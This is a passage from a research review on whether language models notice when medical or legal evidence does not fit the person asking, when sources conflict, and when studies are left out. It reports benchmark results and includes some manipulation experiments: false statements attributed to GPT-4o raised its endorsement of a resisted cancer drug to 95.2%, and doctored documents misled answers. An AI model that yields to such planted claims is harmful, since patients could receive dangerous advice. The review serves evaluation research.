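Even when a matcher gives a reason, that reason may not have driven its decision. VERDICT took patients whom other matchers had rejected and edited their records so that the stated reasons no longer held. The matchers that relied on a language model alone changed their decision in only 26.6% to 65.0% of cases. A clinician judged about 80% of the sampled edits to be valid, so faulty edits explain some of the unchanged decisions but probably not most. Some rejections may also have had other grounds that the matcher didn't list. If a chatbot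 has the same weakness, the difference it names in a flag may not be what changed its advice.

These results have two further limits as evidence about flagging. First, the model gets the trial's criteria as a list, with instructions to check them, whereas a chatbot may get only a passage that omits the exclusions. Second, a person can be ineligible for a trial whose results still apply to them. Trials exclude people who can't attend appointments or don't speak the right language, and neither is usually a reason to expect a drug to work differently, so a chatbot that flagged every failed criterion would flag too much.

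### Drugs that a patient's cancer resists

Mismatches between evidence and patient are unusually clear in cancer treatment, because a single mutation can stop a drug from working. The leukaemia drug imatinib, for example, doesn't work against cancers with the T315I mutation in the gene ABL1. An answer that recommended imatinib to a patient with that mutation would be badly wrong, even if it accurately cited a trial in other patients.

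*From Mutation to Medication* (Ashrafi and Daneshjou, 2026) tested ten models on 1,464 cases in which a curated database records that a mutation makes a cancer resistant to a drug. Each model read a short case that named the cancer, the mutation and a proposed drug, and judged whether the drug was suitable for that patient's mutation. It could strongly recommend the drug, suggest considering it, say the evidence was insufficient, or advise against it. Either of the first two answers counted as an endorsement.

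In the main experiment, nine models endorsed the drug in 21.8% to 81.4% of 312 resistance cases from the CIViC database. These rates are hard to interpret alone, because a model can score badly just by agreeing with whatever the prompt proposes. Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, endorsed the drug in 81.4% of the resistance cases and 82.3% of control cases, in which the mutation makes the cancer respond. Ashrafi and Daneshjou therefore compared resistance and control cases with the same gene and strength of evidence.

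| Model | Endorses drug, resistant cancer | Endorses drug, responsive cancer | Matched difference (points) | Strongly recommends drug, resistant cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.7% | 70.1% | 39.7 | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.5% | 69.4% | 35.9 | 20.8% |
| o4-mini | 21.8% | 61.7% | 29.0 | 13.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.6% | 79.4% | 23.0 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o | 54.2% | 79.9% | 16.7 | 5.8% |
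| GPT-4o-mini | 72.4% | 86.8% | 5.3 | 15.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81.4% | 82.3% | −2.1 | 19.2% |

The matched difference covers only cases that have a counterpart, so it doesn't equal the gap between the two endorsement columns. The differences for the bottom two models could easily be due to chance. GPT-5, which the researchers added later, had a difference of 38.9 points, but it strongly recommended a resisted drug in 11.9% of cases. That is more often than GPT-4o, which was much worse at telling the two kinds of case apart.

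Some of these apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements with the database. A second database, OncoKB, had assessments for 175 of the 312 cases and confirmed resistance in only 41. In those 41 cases, where both databases reported resistance, four models from three companies each endorsed the drug at most 2.4% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 was a worrying exception and strongly recommended the drug 39.0% of the time.

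Ashrafi and Daneshjou also asked the models, in a separate prompt, whether each mutation is associated with resistance to the drug. GPT-4o-mini said yes more often than any other model, in 88.5% of cases, but it still endorsed the drug in 78.3% of those cases. Claude Opus 5 endorsed the drug in only 9.9% of the cases where it said yes. GPT-4o-mini could state the relevant fact but often failed to apply it to the recommendation.

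When the prompt quoted a model's own statement that the mutation confers resistance, endorsement of the drug fell to between 0% and 3.5%. But when the prompt falsely told GPT-4o that it had concluded the opposite, its endorsement rose to 95.2%, from 60.5% with no quotation. The models largely followed whatever conclusion the prompt attributed to them, though Claude Opus 5 and o4-mini were much harder to mislead.

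The condition closest to RAG added the database's statement about resistance to the prompt as if a search had found it. Strong recommendations of resisted drugs fell to between 0.3% and 3.5%. The seven models in this condition still endorsed the drug in 6.1% to 23.1% of cases, mostly by suggesting the doctor consider it, which can be defensible when the evidence of resistance is weak. This was an easy version of the task because the added text was about the patient's own mutation. When a person with diabetes asks about SPRINT, the model has to notice that the trial studied people without diabetes.

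No clinicians answered the same cases, so we don't know how often doctors would get them wrong. The researchers' preregistered analysis gave weak results, and they chose the matched difference after seeing those results. The cases also left out patients' earlier treatments, which affect the choice of a cancer drug. The main limit for flagging is that the question directs the model to the mutation. A harder test would be a patient asking "Is imatinib a good drug for leukaemia?" and mentioning T315I only in passing.

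### Claims that are true in general

*MediEval* (Qu and Färber, 2025) tests whether models can keep general medical knowledge separate from what they know about a particular patient. A model reads part of a real hospital record and a medical statement, then decides whether the statement is true and whether the record supports it. One statement is that reflux disease may be treated with aluminium hydroxide, an antacid. This is true in general, but the patient's record mentions only other medicines, so the right label is "true but unsupported".

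GPT-5 labelled 19.3% of such statements as true and supported, and GPT-4o labelled 46.7% that way. Open-weight models did so for 20.5% to 40.9%, even after training on the task. Qu and Färber suggest that models treat drugs of the same class as interchangeable, so they take a record that mentions one antacid as support for a claim about another. After Qu and Färber trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer supported statements to merely true ones, with an extra penalty for confident mistakes, its rate fell from 28.2% to 18.2%.

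"Unsupported" here means that the record doesn't mention the treatment. Aluminium hydroxide might still have suited this patient. The test therefore measures whether a model mistakes a general fact for a fact about the person, a common error that occurs before any comparison with a study begins. It doesn't measure whether a model would notice that a treatment is a poor fit.

*Position* (2026), a paper arguing that medical AI neglects what happens to patients, describes an answer that fit the patient badly. It gave OpenEvidence, a search assistant for doctors, the case of a heart patient with a prescribing cascade, in which doctors prescribe one drug to treat the side effects of another. The patient's real physician had succeeded by reducing the number of pills. OpenEvidence relied on guidelines, missed the cascade and recommended a higher dose of furosemide, a drug that removes excess fluid.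 One case can't establish how often this happens, but it illustrates how a recommendation that suits most patients can make things worse for one of them.

### Retrieved passages that don't fit

A RAG system has to find suitable evidence before it can compare that evidence with the person asking. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) is the largest expert evaluation of medical RAG. In it, 18 medical experts made 80,502 judgements about answers to 200 questions, half from real patients and half in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B answered each question with and without 16 retrieved passages.

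Only 22% of the retrieved passages were relevant, meaning that they supported at least one essential point of the expert answer. For 31% of questions, none of the 16 passages was relevant. The share of relevant passages was lower for exam-style questions (15%) than for patients' questions (28%), which Kim and colleagues attribute to the dense clinical detail in the exam cases. The details a model needs to judge whether a source applies to the asker can also make the search worse.

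The models then chose poorly from the passages they had. GPT-4o cited 1.8 of the roughly 3.5 relevant passages per question, along with 2.6 irrelevant ones. Llama cited 1.2 relevant and 1.6 irrelevant passages. Of GPT-4o's statements that cited irrelevant passages, 95.2% were correct, compared with 97.1% of those that cited relevant ones. Checking whether an answer is true would therefore rarely reveal that its source was unsuitable.

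The experts judged whether a passage supported the expected answer, not whether it concerned people like the patient. A trial in the wrong population could count as relevant, so the 22% does not measure population fit. Also requiring a matching population could only have lowered the figure. The models are also old, and current systems can search repeatedly and read whole papers.

The wording of a question can also determine which evidence the model sees. *MAM-AI* (2026), a system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, received two descriptions of the same pregnant patient. One said "severe nausea" and the other used the medical name, hyperemesis gravidarum. The searches returned different passages, and the answers differed greatly even though the collection contained the right treatment advice for both. When a retrieved passage was related to the question but didn't quite match it, the small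 model tended to give a vague answer. A nurse wouldn't learn from such an answer that the source was about something else, though vagueness may be safer than a confident mistake.

### Why few tests measure unprompted flags

None of these experiments tests the simple case in which a person with diabetes asks about a blood-pressure target and gets an answer based on SPRINT. The trial-matching prompts tell the model to check eligibility, the cancer prompts ask about the mutation, and MediEval includes "true but unsupported" as one of four labels, so all three alert the model to a possible mismatch. Kim and colleagues let the models write freely, but nobody graded whether the answers mentioned differences between the patient and the people in the sources.

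Few tests change only the population and count unprompted flags, so nobody has a good estimate of how often models raise them. Success on the existing tests shows that a model can make the comparison when told to, but not that it would do so in an ordinary conversation. Failure is also hard to interpret, because a model that recommends the wrong cancer drug may have lacked the knowledge rather than overlooked the patient.

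In *HealMed* (2026), ten models answered open-ended medical questions in nine languages, and an AI judge found problems with demographic applicability in fewer than 3% of answers in every language group. This low rate doesn't show that models notice when a source concerns someone else, because they didn't have to base their answers on a study whose population could differ from the asker's. The researchers also compared the judge with medical experts only on other criteria, such as safety and completeness, and the agreement was poor in Japanese.

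A better test would keep the question and the SPRINT report the same and vary only the person asking. In the first version, the user mentions having type 2 diabetes, which would have excluded them from the trial. In the second, the user would have qualified, and in the third, they would have qualified but mention being left-handed. A good model would flag the exclusion only in the first version. Graders would also need to check that the flag is specific to diabetes, so that a stock disclaimer doesn't count.

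Such a test also needs a baseline for random variation. *Compared to What?* (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 exam cases and separately reworded the cases without changing their meaning. The two kinds of edit changed the models' answers about equally often, in 14.9% and 14.1% of cases respectively. Without the rewording, a researcher might have concluded that the models were responding to gender. Similarly, if a flag appears when the user mentions diabetes, researchers have to check that it doesn't appear as often after a rewording that keeps the meaning the same.

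### Out of date or out of place

Evidence can also be a poor fit because it comes from a different time. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses 721 multiple-choice questions built from pairs of guidelines that the same organisation issued on the same topic in different years. The options included the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know".

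| Model | Current recommendation | Outdated recommendation | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 36.7% |

GPT-4o chose the outdated recommendation least often of these four, mainly because it said much more often that it didn't know. Accuracy fell gradually for more recent guidelines rather than dropping sharply at a model's training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest this is because newer advice appears less often in the training text than long-established advice. A developer therefore can't assume a model is up to date on everything before its cutoff.

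The models were much worse at recalling what older guidelines had recommended. Their accuracy on these questions was 25% to 54% of their accuracy on questions about current guidelines. To flag that a recommendation has been replaced, a model has to know which year it belongs to. The effect of search tools ranged from a 3% loss to a 14% gain. The questions were multiple choice, so they don't measure whether a model would warn a user that a guideline it had cited was out of date.

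In law, time and place can decide whether a source counts at all. A medical trial from one country is usually still some evidence about patients in another. A court ruling from another jurisdiction may persuade a judge but doesn't bind them, and a ruling that a higher court has overruled is no longer good law, even if a model quotes it accurately.

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested commercial legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on more than 200 questions. The tools use RAG, and their makers had advertised them as avoiding invented citations. Between 17% and 33% of their answers contained a hallucination, defined as a false statement or a citation to a source that doesn't support the claim. One cause was what the researchers call inapplicable authority, a real source that doesn't govern the question, for example because it comes from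 the wrong jurisdiction or a court has overruled it. The 17% to 33% range covers all hallucinations, so the share due to inapplicable authority is smaller.

In one example, Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion restrictions with the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, a 1992 US Supreme Court decision. The case is real and did set that standard, but the court overruled it in 2022. A model could have caught this more easily than most mismatches between a medical source and a patient, because legal publishers maintain databases that record when a later court has overruled a case. Medicine has no comparable database of the patients to whom each trial's result doesn't apply.

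## Conflict: when the studies disagree

Two sources can both apply to the person asking and still give different answers. They conflict when they answer the same question and their answers can't both be true. Many apparent conflicts aren't real ones, because the sources answer slightly different questions.

*DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) sorts disagreements between web pages by cause and describes how a good answer would handle each kind.

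| Kind | Example | What a good answer does |
|---|---|---|
| Complementary information (answers to different questions) | Whether public transport is faster than driving, which depends on the city | Combines the answers without presenting them as a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes (real disagreement) | Whether fasting helps people with diabetes | Describes the disagreement and summarises each view neutrally |
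| Outdated information | Pages that put the number of countries with same-sex marriage at 35, 37 or 38 | Gives the newest figure, perhaps mentioning older ones |
| Misinformation (error) | A page that gives the date of a television season's last episode as its release date | Ignores the false page |

A fifth category, "no conflict", calls for a direct answer with no alternative views.

A reader can separate complementary information from real disagreement by asking whether one person could believe all the sources at once. Search results for "When did Toyota first come?" give 1933, 1937 and 1955, among other dates. The short excerpts on the search page don't explain why the dates differ, but the full articles show that they belong to different events in the company's history, such as the release of its first cars, so a person can believe all of them.

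A response that suits one kind of conflict can be wrong for another. Presenting the two television dates as rival views treats a mistake as a respectable opinion. But if an answer settles the fasting question by picking the newest page, it hides the fact that the question is still open.

Real cases can also involve more than one kind of conflict. Of the pages on fasting, one reports that a few small studies found weight loss and lower insulin needs, another advises people with diabetes against the diet, and a third calls it an effective option for type 2 diabetes. Someone with type 1 diabetes needs to know that the favourable results concern weight and insulin, and that the third page's recommendation covers only type 2. Summarising the pages as "experts disagree" would be fair, but it would omit both facts.

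### When a difference explains the contradiction

Studies of the same treatment usually differ in their patients, doses or outcomes, so PICO is the first place to look for an explanation.

*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial and a Cochrane review whose findings concern different outcomes but could be mistaken for a conflict. The trial compared daily testing with ten days of isolation for people at schools who had been in contact with a Covid-19 case. Symptomatic infections were about equally common in both groups (rate ratio 0.96, interval 0.75 to 1.22). The Cochrane reviewers used this trial to assess the effect on any infection, including those without symptoms, and judged it uncertain, partly because many staff test results were missing.

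Studies can also disagree because they used different doses. Beta-blockers are drugs that slow the heart, and trials in heart failure found that they reduced deaths by different amounts. *Core GRADE 3* (Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues, 2025) discusses an analysis in which each further reduction of five beats per minute was associated with an 18% lower risk of death. A small benefit in one trial and a large benefit in another could therefore both be correct results for the doses used.

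But a plausible explanation can be wrong. Another review in the same paper asked whether people with both HIV and tuberculosis should start HIV treatment early or late. The reviewers expected early treatment to be worse for people with very low counts of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, because those people have more harmful immune reactions. Instead, the results suggested that if anyone benefited from early treatment, people with low counts were more likely to, though the difference could have been chance (P = 0.12). A language model can easily write a convincing biological explanation for either result, so it needs some way to test the explanation before including it in a flag.

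### How reviewers test an explanation

GRADE reviewers judge inconsistency by looking at a forest plot, which charts each study's estimate and confidence interval. They check how far apart the estimates are, how much the intervals overlap, and whether the estimates fall on the same side of a threshold, which can be either no effect or the smallest effect that matters to patients.

Guyatt and colleagues illustrate this with two invented sets of four trials. The figures are relative risks.

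| | Consistent set | Inconsistent set |
|---|---|---|
| Trial 1 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Trial 2 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Trial 3 | 0.76 | 1.25 |
| Trial 4 | 0.71 | 1.17 |
| Pooled result (95% interval) | 0.73 (0.63 to 0.84) | 0.74 (0.64 to 0.86) |
| I² | 0% | 93% |

The two sets of trials have almost identical pooled results, so a model that cited only those results would tell readers the same thing about both. But in the inconsistent set, two trials found that the treatment more than halved the risk, two found that it might raise the risk, and none found an effect close to the pooled one.

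I² estimates how much of the variation between results is due to real differences rather than chance. It can mislead when the individual studies are precise, because even unimportant differences can then produce a high I². In 13 trials of injecting painkillers around the joint during knee replacement, I² was 95%, which suggests severe disagreement. Yet 12 of the trials found less pain with the injections and the other found no difference, so the only serious conflict is about whether the injections help enough to matter. If patients need a reduction of at least 10 points on a 100-point pain scale to notice a benefit, eight trials reached that threshold and five did not, and Guyatt and colleagues would lower their rating of the evidence.

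Reviewers also have to compare results on the right scale. For outcomes that either happen or don't, such as death, GRADE reviewers look for inconsistency in relative effects, because absolute benefits vary with baseline risk even when the relative effect is constant.

If the results do disagree, reviewers test whether some characteristic of the patients or the treatment explains it. They should choose a few candidates in advance, ideally no more than three, and predict the direction of each difference. Guyatt and colleagues put the burden of proof on anyone who claims a subgroup effect, because most such claims turn out to be chance. They ask these questions of a claim:

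- Does it rest on comparisons within trials? If one trial tests both a high and a low dose, little else differs between the groups. Separate trials of each dose may also differ in their patients, hospitals and follow-up.
- How likely is it that chance alone would produce a difference this large? A test of interaction answers this by comparing the effects in the subgroups directly.
- How many explanations did the researchers try, and did they report them all?

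The beta-blocker finding does well on some of these and badly on others. Its P value for interaction was 0.006, and the researchers had planned the analysis. But they tested 12 hypotheses, and if none were true and the tests were independent, at least one would still produce a P value that low about 7% of the time. The finding also depends entirely on comparisons between trials. It was rated moderately credible using a formal checklist called ICEMAN, which was enough for Guyatt and colleagues to suggest that doctors use doses that slow the heart substantially but safely. By the same standards, diabetes is a weak explanation for the gap between the SPRINT and ACCORD results, because neither trial enrolled both people with diabetes and people without it.

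A flag can reflect this level of credibility:

> Trials of beta-blockers in heart failure have produced different estimates of how many deaths the drugs prevent. The benefit tended to be larger when the drug slowed the heart more, so you may want to ask your doctor whether your dose is right. This pattern comes from comparing separate trials, so another difference between them could explain it.

Differences between studies can also be reassuring. If trials with different kinds of patients and different doses all find similar effects, a new patient has more reason to expect that effect than if the trials had all enrolled the same kind of person.

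### How models handle conflicting web pages

CONFLICTS, the benchmark that Cattan and colleagues built around their categories, has 458 queries with about nine Google results each. Two annotators with linguistic expertise independently labelled the kind of conflict and resolved their disagreements, and a third expert reviewed the result. They found no conflict in 161 queries, complementary information in 115, conflicting opinions or research in 115, outdated information in 62 and misinformation in 5.

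The researchers then checked how often models' answers showed the desired behaviour. They used a plain prompt, a two-step version in which the model first named the kind of conflict, and a version that supplied the experts' label. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash with its thinking mode on:

| Kind | Plain prompt | Model names the kind first | Given the experts' label |
|---|---|---|---|
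| No conflict | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Complementary information | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |

When opinions or research conflicted, models failed by giving only one view, or by giving several while strongly favoring one. When there was no conflict, they often failed by hedging or offering alternative answers, which is a form of over-flagging.

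Naming the kind of conflict first therefore reduces hidden disagreements but adds unnecessary hedges. In this benchmark, it produced about 43 more good answers to questions with real disagreement (a gain of 37.1 percentage points) and about 6 fewer to questions with none (a loss of 3.7 points). But Cattan and colleagues chose queries likely to produce conflicts, and ordinary users may ask far more questions that have a settled answer. If both errors are equally bad, and one ignores the other kinds of question, the two-step method does more harm than good once settled questions outnumber contested ones by more than about ten to one. For a medical decision, a hidden disagreement is probably worse than an unnecessary hedge, so the method would be worth using at higher ratios too.

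The last column suggests that the loss is avoidable. The model did better on both kinds of question when it had the correct label, so the loss probably comes from seeing conflicts that aren't there. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the correct label for only 65.3% of queries.

A rerun in October 2026 casts doubt on the size of the gain. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used the same answer prompt on 406 of the queries, but a different grading prompt. Without first naming the kind of conflict, Gemini 2.5 Flash, this time with thinking off, already behaved as desired on 82.4% of the questions with conflicting opinions or research. Over all questions, naming the kind first raised its score from 87.9% to 91.6% according to one AI judge, but a second judge found no improvement (91.1% without naming, 89.7% with it). Both judges found a clear improvement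 when the model was given the experts' label.

The hosted model may have changed between the two studies, but Khatri and colleagues also note that their judge was more generous. The 36.2% is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often models mishandle real disagreement. Real disagreement may not be the kind of conflict they handle worst, since the plain prompt scored lower on outdated information (72.7%) in the rerun. Neither judge in the rerun had the search results, so they could check whether an answer described a disagreement but not whether it described the right one.

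Newer models are somewhat better at naming the kind of conflict. Gemini 3.8 Flash got 70.0% right, compared with 61.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash in the rerun, but its score fell to 66.7% when it had more time to think. Removing every publication date made no measurable difference. The models seemed to recognise old pages from phrases such as "as of", so they might mistake an outdated page without such phrases for a current one.

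False sources were harder to detect. Khatri and colleagues took 96 queries without a conflict and rewrote one search result in each to give a plausible wrong answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash identified misinformation in 52.1% of the altered versions and wrongly reported it in 3.1% of the unaltered ones. *ConflictRAG* (2026) describes a system built to detect and resolve conflicts. When the conflict was a difference of opinion, 60.4% of the system's answers were correct, compared with 72% to 77% for the other categories.

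When sources disagree, a good answer also has to show the disagreement in its individual sentences. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) gave three models conflicting passages on 100 contested topics and asked for three-paragraph reports. They split each report into single claims and checked every claim against every passage. For GPT-5.4 Mini, at least one passage supported and at least one contradicted 51.3% of the claims. Instructions to hedge and acknowledge conflicts lowered this share only to 50.4%, and more detailed instructions lowered it to 50.2%. For Qwen3-32B, the detailed instructions raised the share from 53.9% to 55.8%.

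These scores probably make the reports look worse than they were. If a report says "one study found a benefit" and "another found none", each half can count as a conflicted claim, although together they describe the disagreement fairly. The measure also treats a nine-to-one split among passages the same as an even split. In GPT-5.4 Mini's reports, on average only about 15% of the passages that bore on a claim contradicted it, so many of the claims may have matched most of the evidence. Models can detect conflicting evidence when the task is broken into small steps. Liu and colleagues had Gemini 3.5 Flash label each passage separately as supporting a claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. Combining those labels identified the claims with evidence on both sides with an F1 of 0.94.

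### How models handle conflicting trials

Trials can disagree even when all of them were done well, so the reader has to combine their results. Polzak and colleagues tested how well language models do this with MedEvidence, a set of 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. They gave 24 models the studies behind each conclusion, in full where licences allowed and otherwise as abstracts, and asked whether an outcome was higher, lower or no different with one treatment compared with another. The models could also answer "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data".

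The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62.4% of questions, and GPT-4.1 on 60.4%. All the models got the same 53 questions wrong. Accuracy rose steadily with the certainty the reviewers assigned to the evidence. All the models did worst where the right answer was "uncertain effect", which they rarely chose and often confused with "no difference".

Accuracy also rose with what Polzak and colleagues call source concordance. To measure it, they had DeepSeek V3 answer each question from one study at a time and counted the share of studies that led it to the reviewers' answer. When given all the studies together, DeepSeek V3 was right 92.45% of the time if every study had individually led it to the reviewers' answer, and 41.21% of the time if none had.

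Concordance measures the studies' agreement with the review, not with each other, so this result does not show that models fail when studies disagree. Three small trials can all be inconclusive, and so agree with each other, while their pooled result shows a clear benefit. Some of the trend is also to be expected, since a model that gets the right answer from each study alone will usually get it from all of them together. The 41.21% is more interesting because it means DeepSeek V3 sometimes reached a conclusion it had not reached from any single study.

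The models also had difficulty without conflicting studies. None reached 60% accuracy even on questions with a single study, and accuracy showed no clear trend with the number of studies. One single-study question was whether the stimulant methylphenidate reduces fatigue in people with Parkinson's disease. The reviewers' answer was "no difference", but DeepSeek V3 answered that the drug does reduce fatigue, because fatigue had fallen significantly in the group taking it and not significantly in the placebo group. That reasoning is invalid because the two falls may be nearly the same size.

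The same mistake can make trials appear to conflict when they don't. Polzak and colleagues describe a question about whether a surgical drain affects the formation of lymphocysts, pockets of fluid that can form after surgery. One trial found more complications with a drain but less free fluid on ultrasound, and the other found no significant difference in lymphocysts. DeepSeek V3 classified the evidence as conflicting and answered "uncertain effect". It had used free fluid as a stand-in for lymphocysts, and it treated a significant result and a non-significant one as contradictory without comparing the effect sizes. The reviewers had pooled the trials and found no significant difference.

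DeepSeek V3's answer was still not absurd. The annotators recorded "no significant difference" as "no difference", even though a non-significant result may not rule out a substantial effect. Some of the models' apparent confusion between "no difference" and "uncertain effect" may come from this labelling rule.

Polzak and colleagues also tried a prompt modelled on expert practice. The model had to summarise each study's design and population, grade the study with a table of evidence levels, and then answer from the summaries. This helped the five weakest models but lowered DeepSeek V3's accuracy by nearly 20%, and models still did worse on low-certainty evidence. DeepSeek V3's accuracy may have dropped because the final step used the summaries instead of the studies, which left out numbers a strong model could have used. The table also ranks studies by design, with randomised trials near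 the top, so it offers little help when two randomised trials disagree.

All 24 models are now old. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 models were indistinguishable from experts at extracting and appraising evidence from single papers on microbes and cancer, but they still needed to improve at identifying contradictions. Jung and colleagues, who compared models' conclusions with those of Cochrane reviews, also tested consumer tools such as Google AI Overview and OpenEvidence. These tools could find the review, yet their F1 scores were only 0.361 to 0.522, and their conclusions were often incomplete and sometimes contradictory. Their task was easier than the one in MedEvidence, because the review had already resolved the disagreements between studies.

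### False balance

Reporting a disagreement can itself mislead. If 12 trials find that a treatment helps and one does not, an answer that gives each side a paragraph suggests an even split. This is false balance, and a model trained to mention every conflict could produce a lot of it.

CONFLICTS does little to discourage false balance. Its category for conflicting opinions and research includes both "Are humans fundamentally good or evil?" and "Is paracetamol more effective than placebo?", and the desired behaviour for both is a neutral summary of the different views. That suits the first question, but trials can answer the second, at least for a given kind of pain. A model that gave one weak trial as much space as ten good ones might still pass. ConflictScore has a similar problem, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, because it treats a conspiracy website and an authoritative reference equally.

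The best reply to the objection is that an answer should weight each side by the quality and number of its independent studies. A model could then show when a disagreement is lopsided: "Twelve of 13 trials found less pain after these injections, though the size of the benefit varied a lot." This mentions the variation without presenting it as an opposing side.

When a minority of sources disagree because they cover different people, an answer should include their view, however few they are. Liu and colleagues asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, whether everyone should get vaccinated. It found documents with differing views but answered that vaccination was strongly recommended for everyone. A better answer would recommend vaccination in general and name the exceptions, such as people with severe allergies. Only reporting that some sources are in favour and others are against would be worse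 than either answer.

Models seem to be influenced by how many documents support an answer, which is a poor substitute for weighing the studies. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduced RAMDocs, a set of 500 ambiguous questions, each paired with documents that may include false or irrelevant ones. For example, a question about when Michael Jordan was born has two right answers, 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for the professor, while a doctored page gives 1998. A response counted as correct only if it included every valid answer and no false one. With a standard prompt, the best of three models, Llama 3.3 70B, answered 32.6% of the questions correctly. A system in which copies of the model each defended one document and debated the answer reached 34.4%.

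In a smaller experiment, the researchers used questions with two valid answers and no false documents. A single document always supported one answer. As they raised the number supporting the other from one to three, Llama's accuracy fell by up to 8%, which they attribute to the model increasingly dropping the answer with less support. Accuracy fell much more, by 46%, when they added up to three false documents that promoted the same wrong answer. These models are old too, and the questions were about simple facts, but the danger is greater with medical studies because several pages may report the same trial.

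Meta-analysis offers a better way to assign weight. In the simplest version, each study's weight is one divided by the square of its standard error, so precise studies count for more. One of the Cochrane reviews in MedEvidence includes two large trials of a cholera vaccine, from India and Bangladesh:

| | Participants | Relative risk of cholera over two years | Standard error (log scale) | Weight by precision alone | Weight in the review |
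|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattacharya 2013 | 63,998 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 65% | 50.8% |
| Qadri 2015 | 104,542 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 35% | 49.2% |

The smaller trial gave the more precise estimate, so even weighting the trials by number of participants would have been misleading. The review weighted them almost equally because their results differed by far more than chance would explain (I² was 95%). Its method assumes that the true effect varies from place to place. If it does, a very precise result from one place is only a limited guide to the others. The pooled relative risk was 0.36, with a wide interval (0.16 to 0.81).

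A model could report this without false balance by saying where the trials agree and where they don't: "Both large trials found that the vaccine protects against cholera for two years, but one found 76% fewer cases and the other 45% fewer." Someone deciding whether to be vaccinated may need only the first half of that sentence, but a health ministry estimating how many cases a campaign would prevent also needs the two figures.

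Precision weighting doesn't correct for bias. A large, badly run trial can outweigh a small, careful one, which is why GRADE reviewers judge risk of bias separately. A model that weighs conflicting studies to avoid false balance must therefore also judge their quality, and the MedEvidence results suggest that the models of 2025 did this badly. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a model correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it. When asked to reconsider in light of the conflicts among its sources, it switched to the wrong answer, on the grounds that several authoritative documents said chewing was illegal.

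## Selection: what is cited and what is left out

A model can weigh conflicting studies fairly only if it finds them and includes them in its answer. If it cites SPRINT and BPROAD but not ACCORD, readers won't see from the answer that the studies disagree.

For deep research agents, which run many searches and write long cited reports, the standard measure of citation quality is citation recall. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the fraction of claims that their cited sources support. Because citation recall applies the citation-support check to one sentence at a time, it can't detect when a report omits a relevant trial.

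Leaving out a study can raise an answer's citation recall. Suppose an answer makes five claims, and its citations support four of them. The fifth claim describes ACCORD, but its citation links to the wrong page. Deleting that claim raises citation recall from 80% to 100%, but the answer no longer tells the reader about ACCORD.

Hirsch and colleagues raised citation recall by 5% with two simple changes, including telling the main agent not to use uncited information. This gain is useful, but it could have been the same if the agents had received only favourable studies.

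### Where studies drop out

Between the research and the reader, a study can drop out at several points.

| Point | How a study drops out | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Researchers never publish a trial that found no benefit | A register of trials |
| Query | A search for a treatment's benefits misses pages about its failures | A second search with the opposite wording |
| Ranking | The search engine puts the study below the results the agent sees | The full list of results |
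| Opening | The agent sees the title but reads something else | A log of what it opened |
| Stopping | The agent decides it has enough before reaching the study | The log and the remaining results |
| Citing | The agent reads the study and leaves it out | The log and the answer, side by side |

Suppose ten studies have tested a treatment. Score a study +1 if it favours the treatment and −1 if it doesn't. Four favour it and six do not, so the candidate pool averages

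(4 − 6) / 10 = −0.2.

An agent opens three favourable studies and one unfavourable one, which average

(3 − 1) / 4 = +0.5.

The agent can now write four accurate sentences, each with a sound citation, and conclude that most studies favour the treatment. If it cites only the three favourable ones, the reader sees an average of +1. Selective publication can also distort the pool of available studies. If researchers had never published two of the unfavourable studies, the remaining eight would average 0, and even an agent that read all eight would get the wrong figure.

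One misleading search doesn't prove an agent is biased, though. An agent that picked four of these ten studies at random would get at least three favourable ones about 12% of the time (25 of the 210 possible combinations). To distinguish bias from chance, researchers need either many searches or a record of how likely the agent was to make each choice.

### How the question shapes the evidence

People often search for health information with a view already in mind. Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators*, tested how this affects the answers. They sent the search services Google AI Overview and Perplexity 178 queries, 39 about 13 disputed diagnoses and 139 about 28 medical procedures. GPT-4o labelled the answers, for instance by whether they mentioned that a diagnosis was controversial. The researchers spot-checked the labels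 and settled the doubtful ones themselves.

| | Google AI Overview | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the controversy when the query is the diagnosis's name | 100% | 100% |
| Mentions it when the query asks for the symptoms | 56% | 69% |
| Overlap between sources for "why is it safe" and "why is it dangerous" | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Gives any statistics on how common complications are, when asked about complications | 4% | 5% |
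| Mentions the procedure's benefits, when asked about complications | 6% | 10% |

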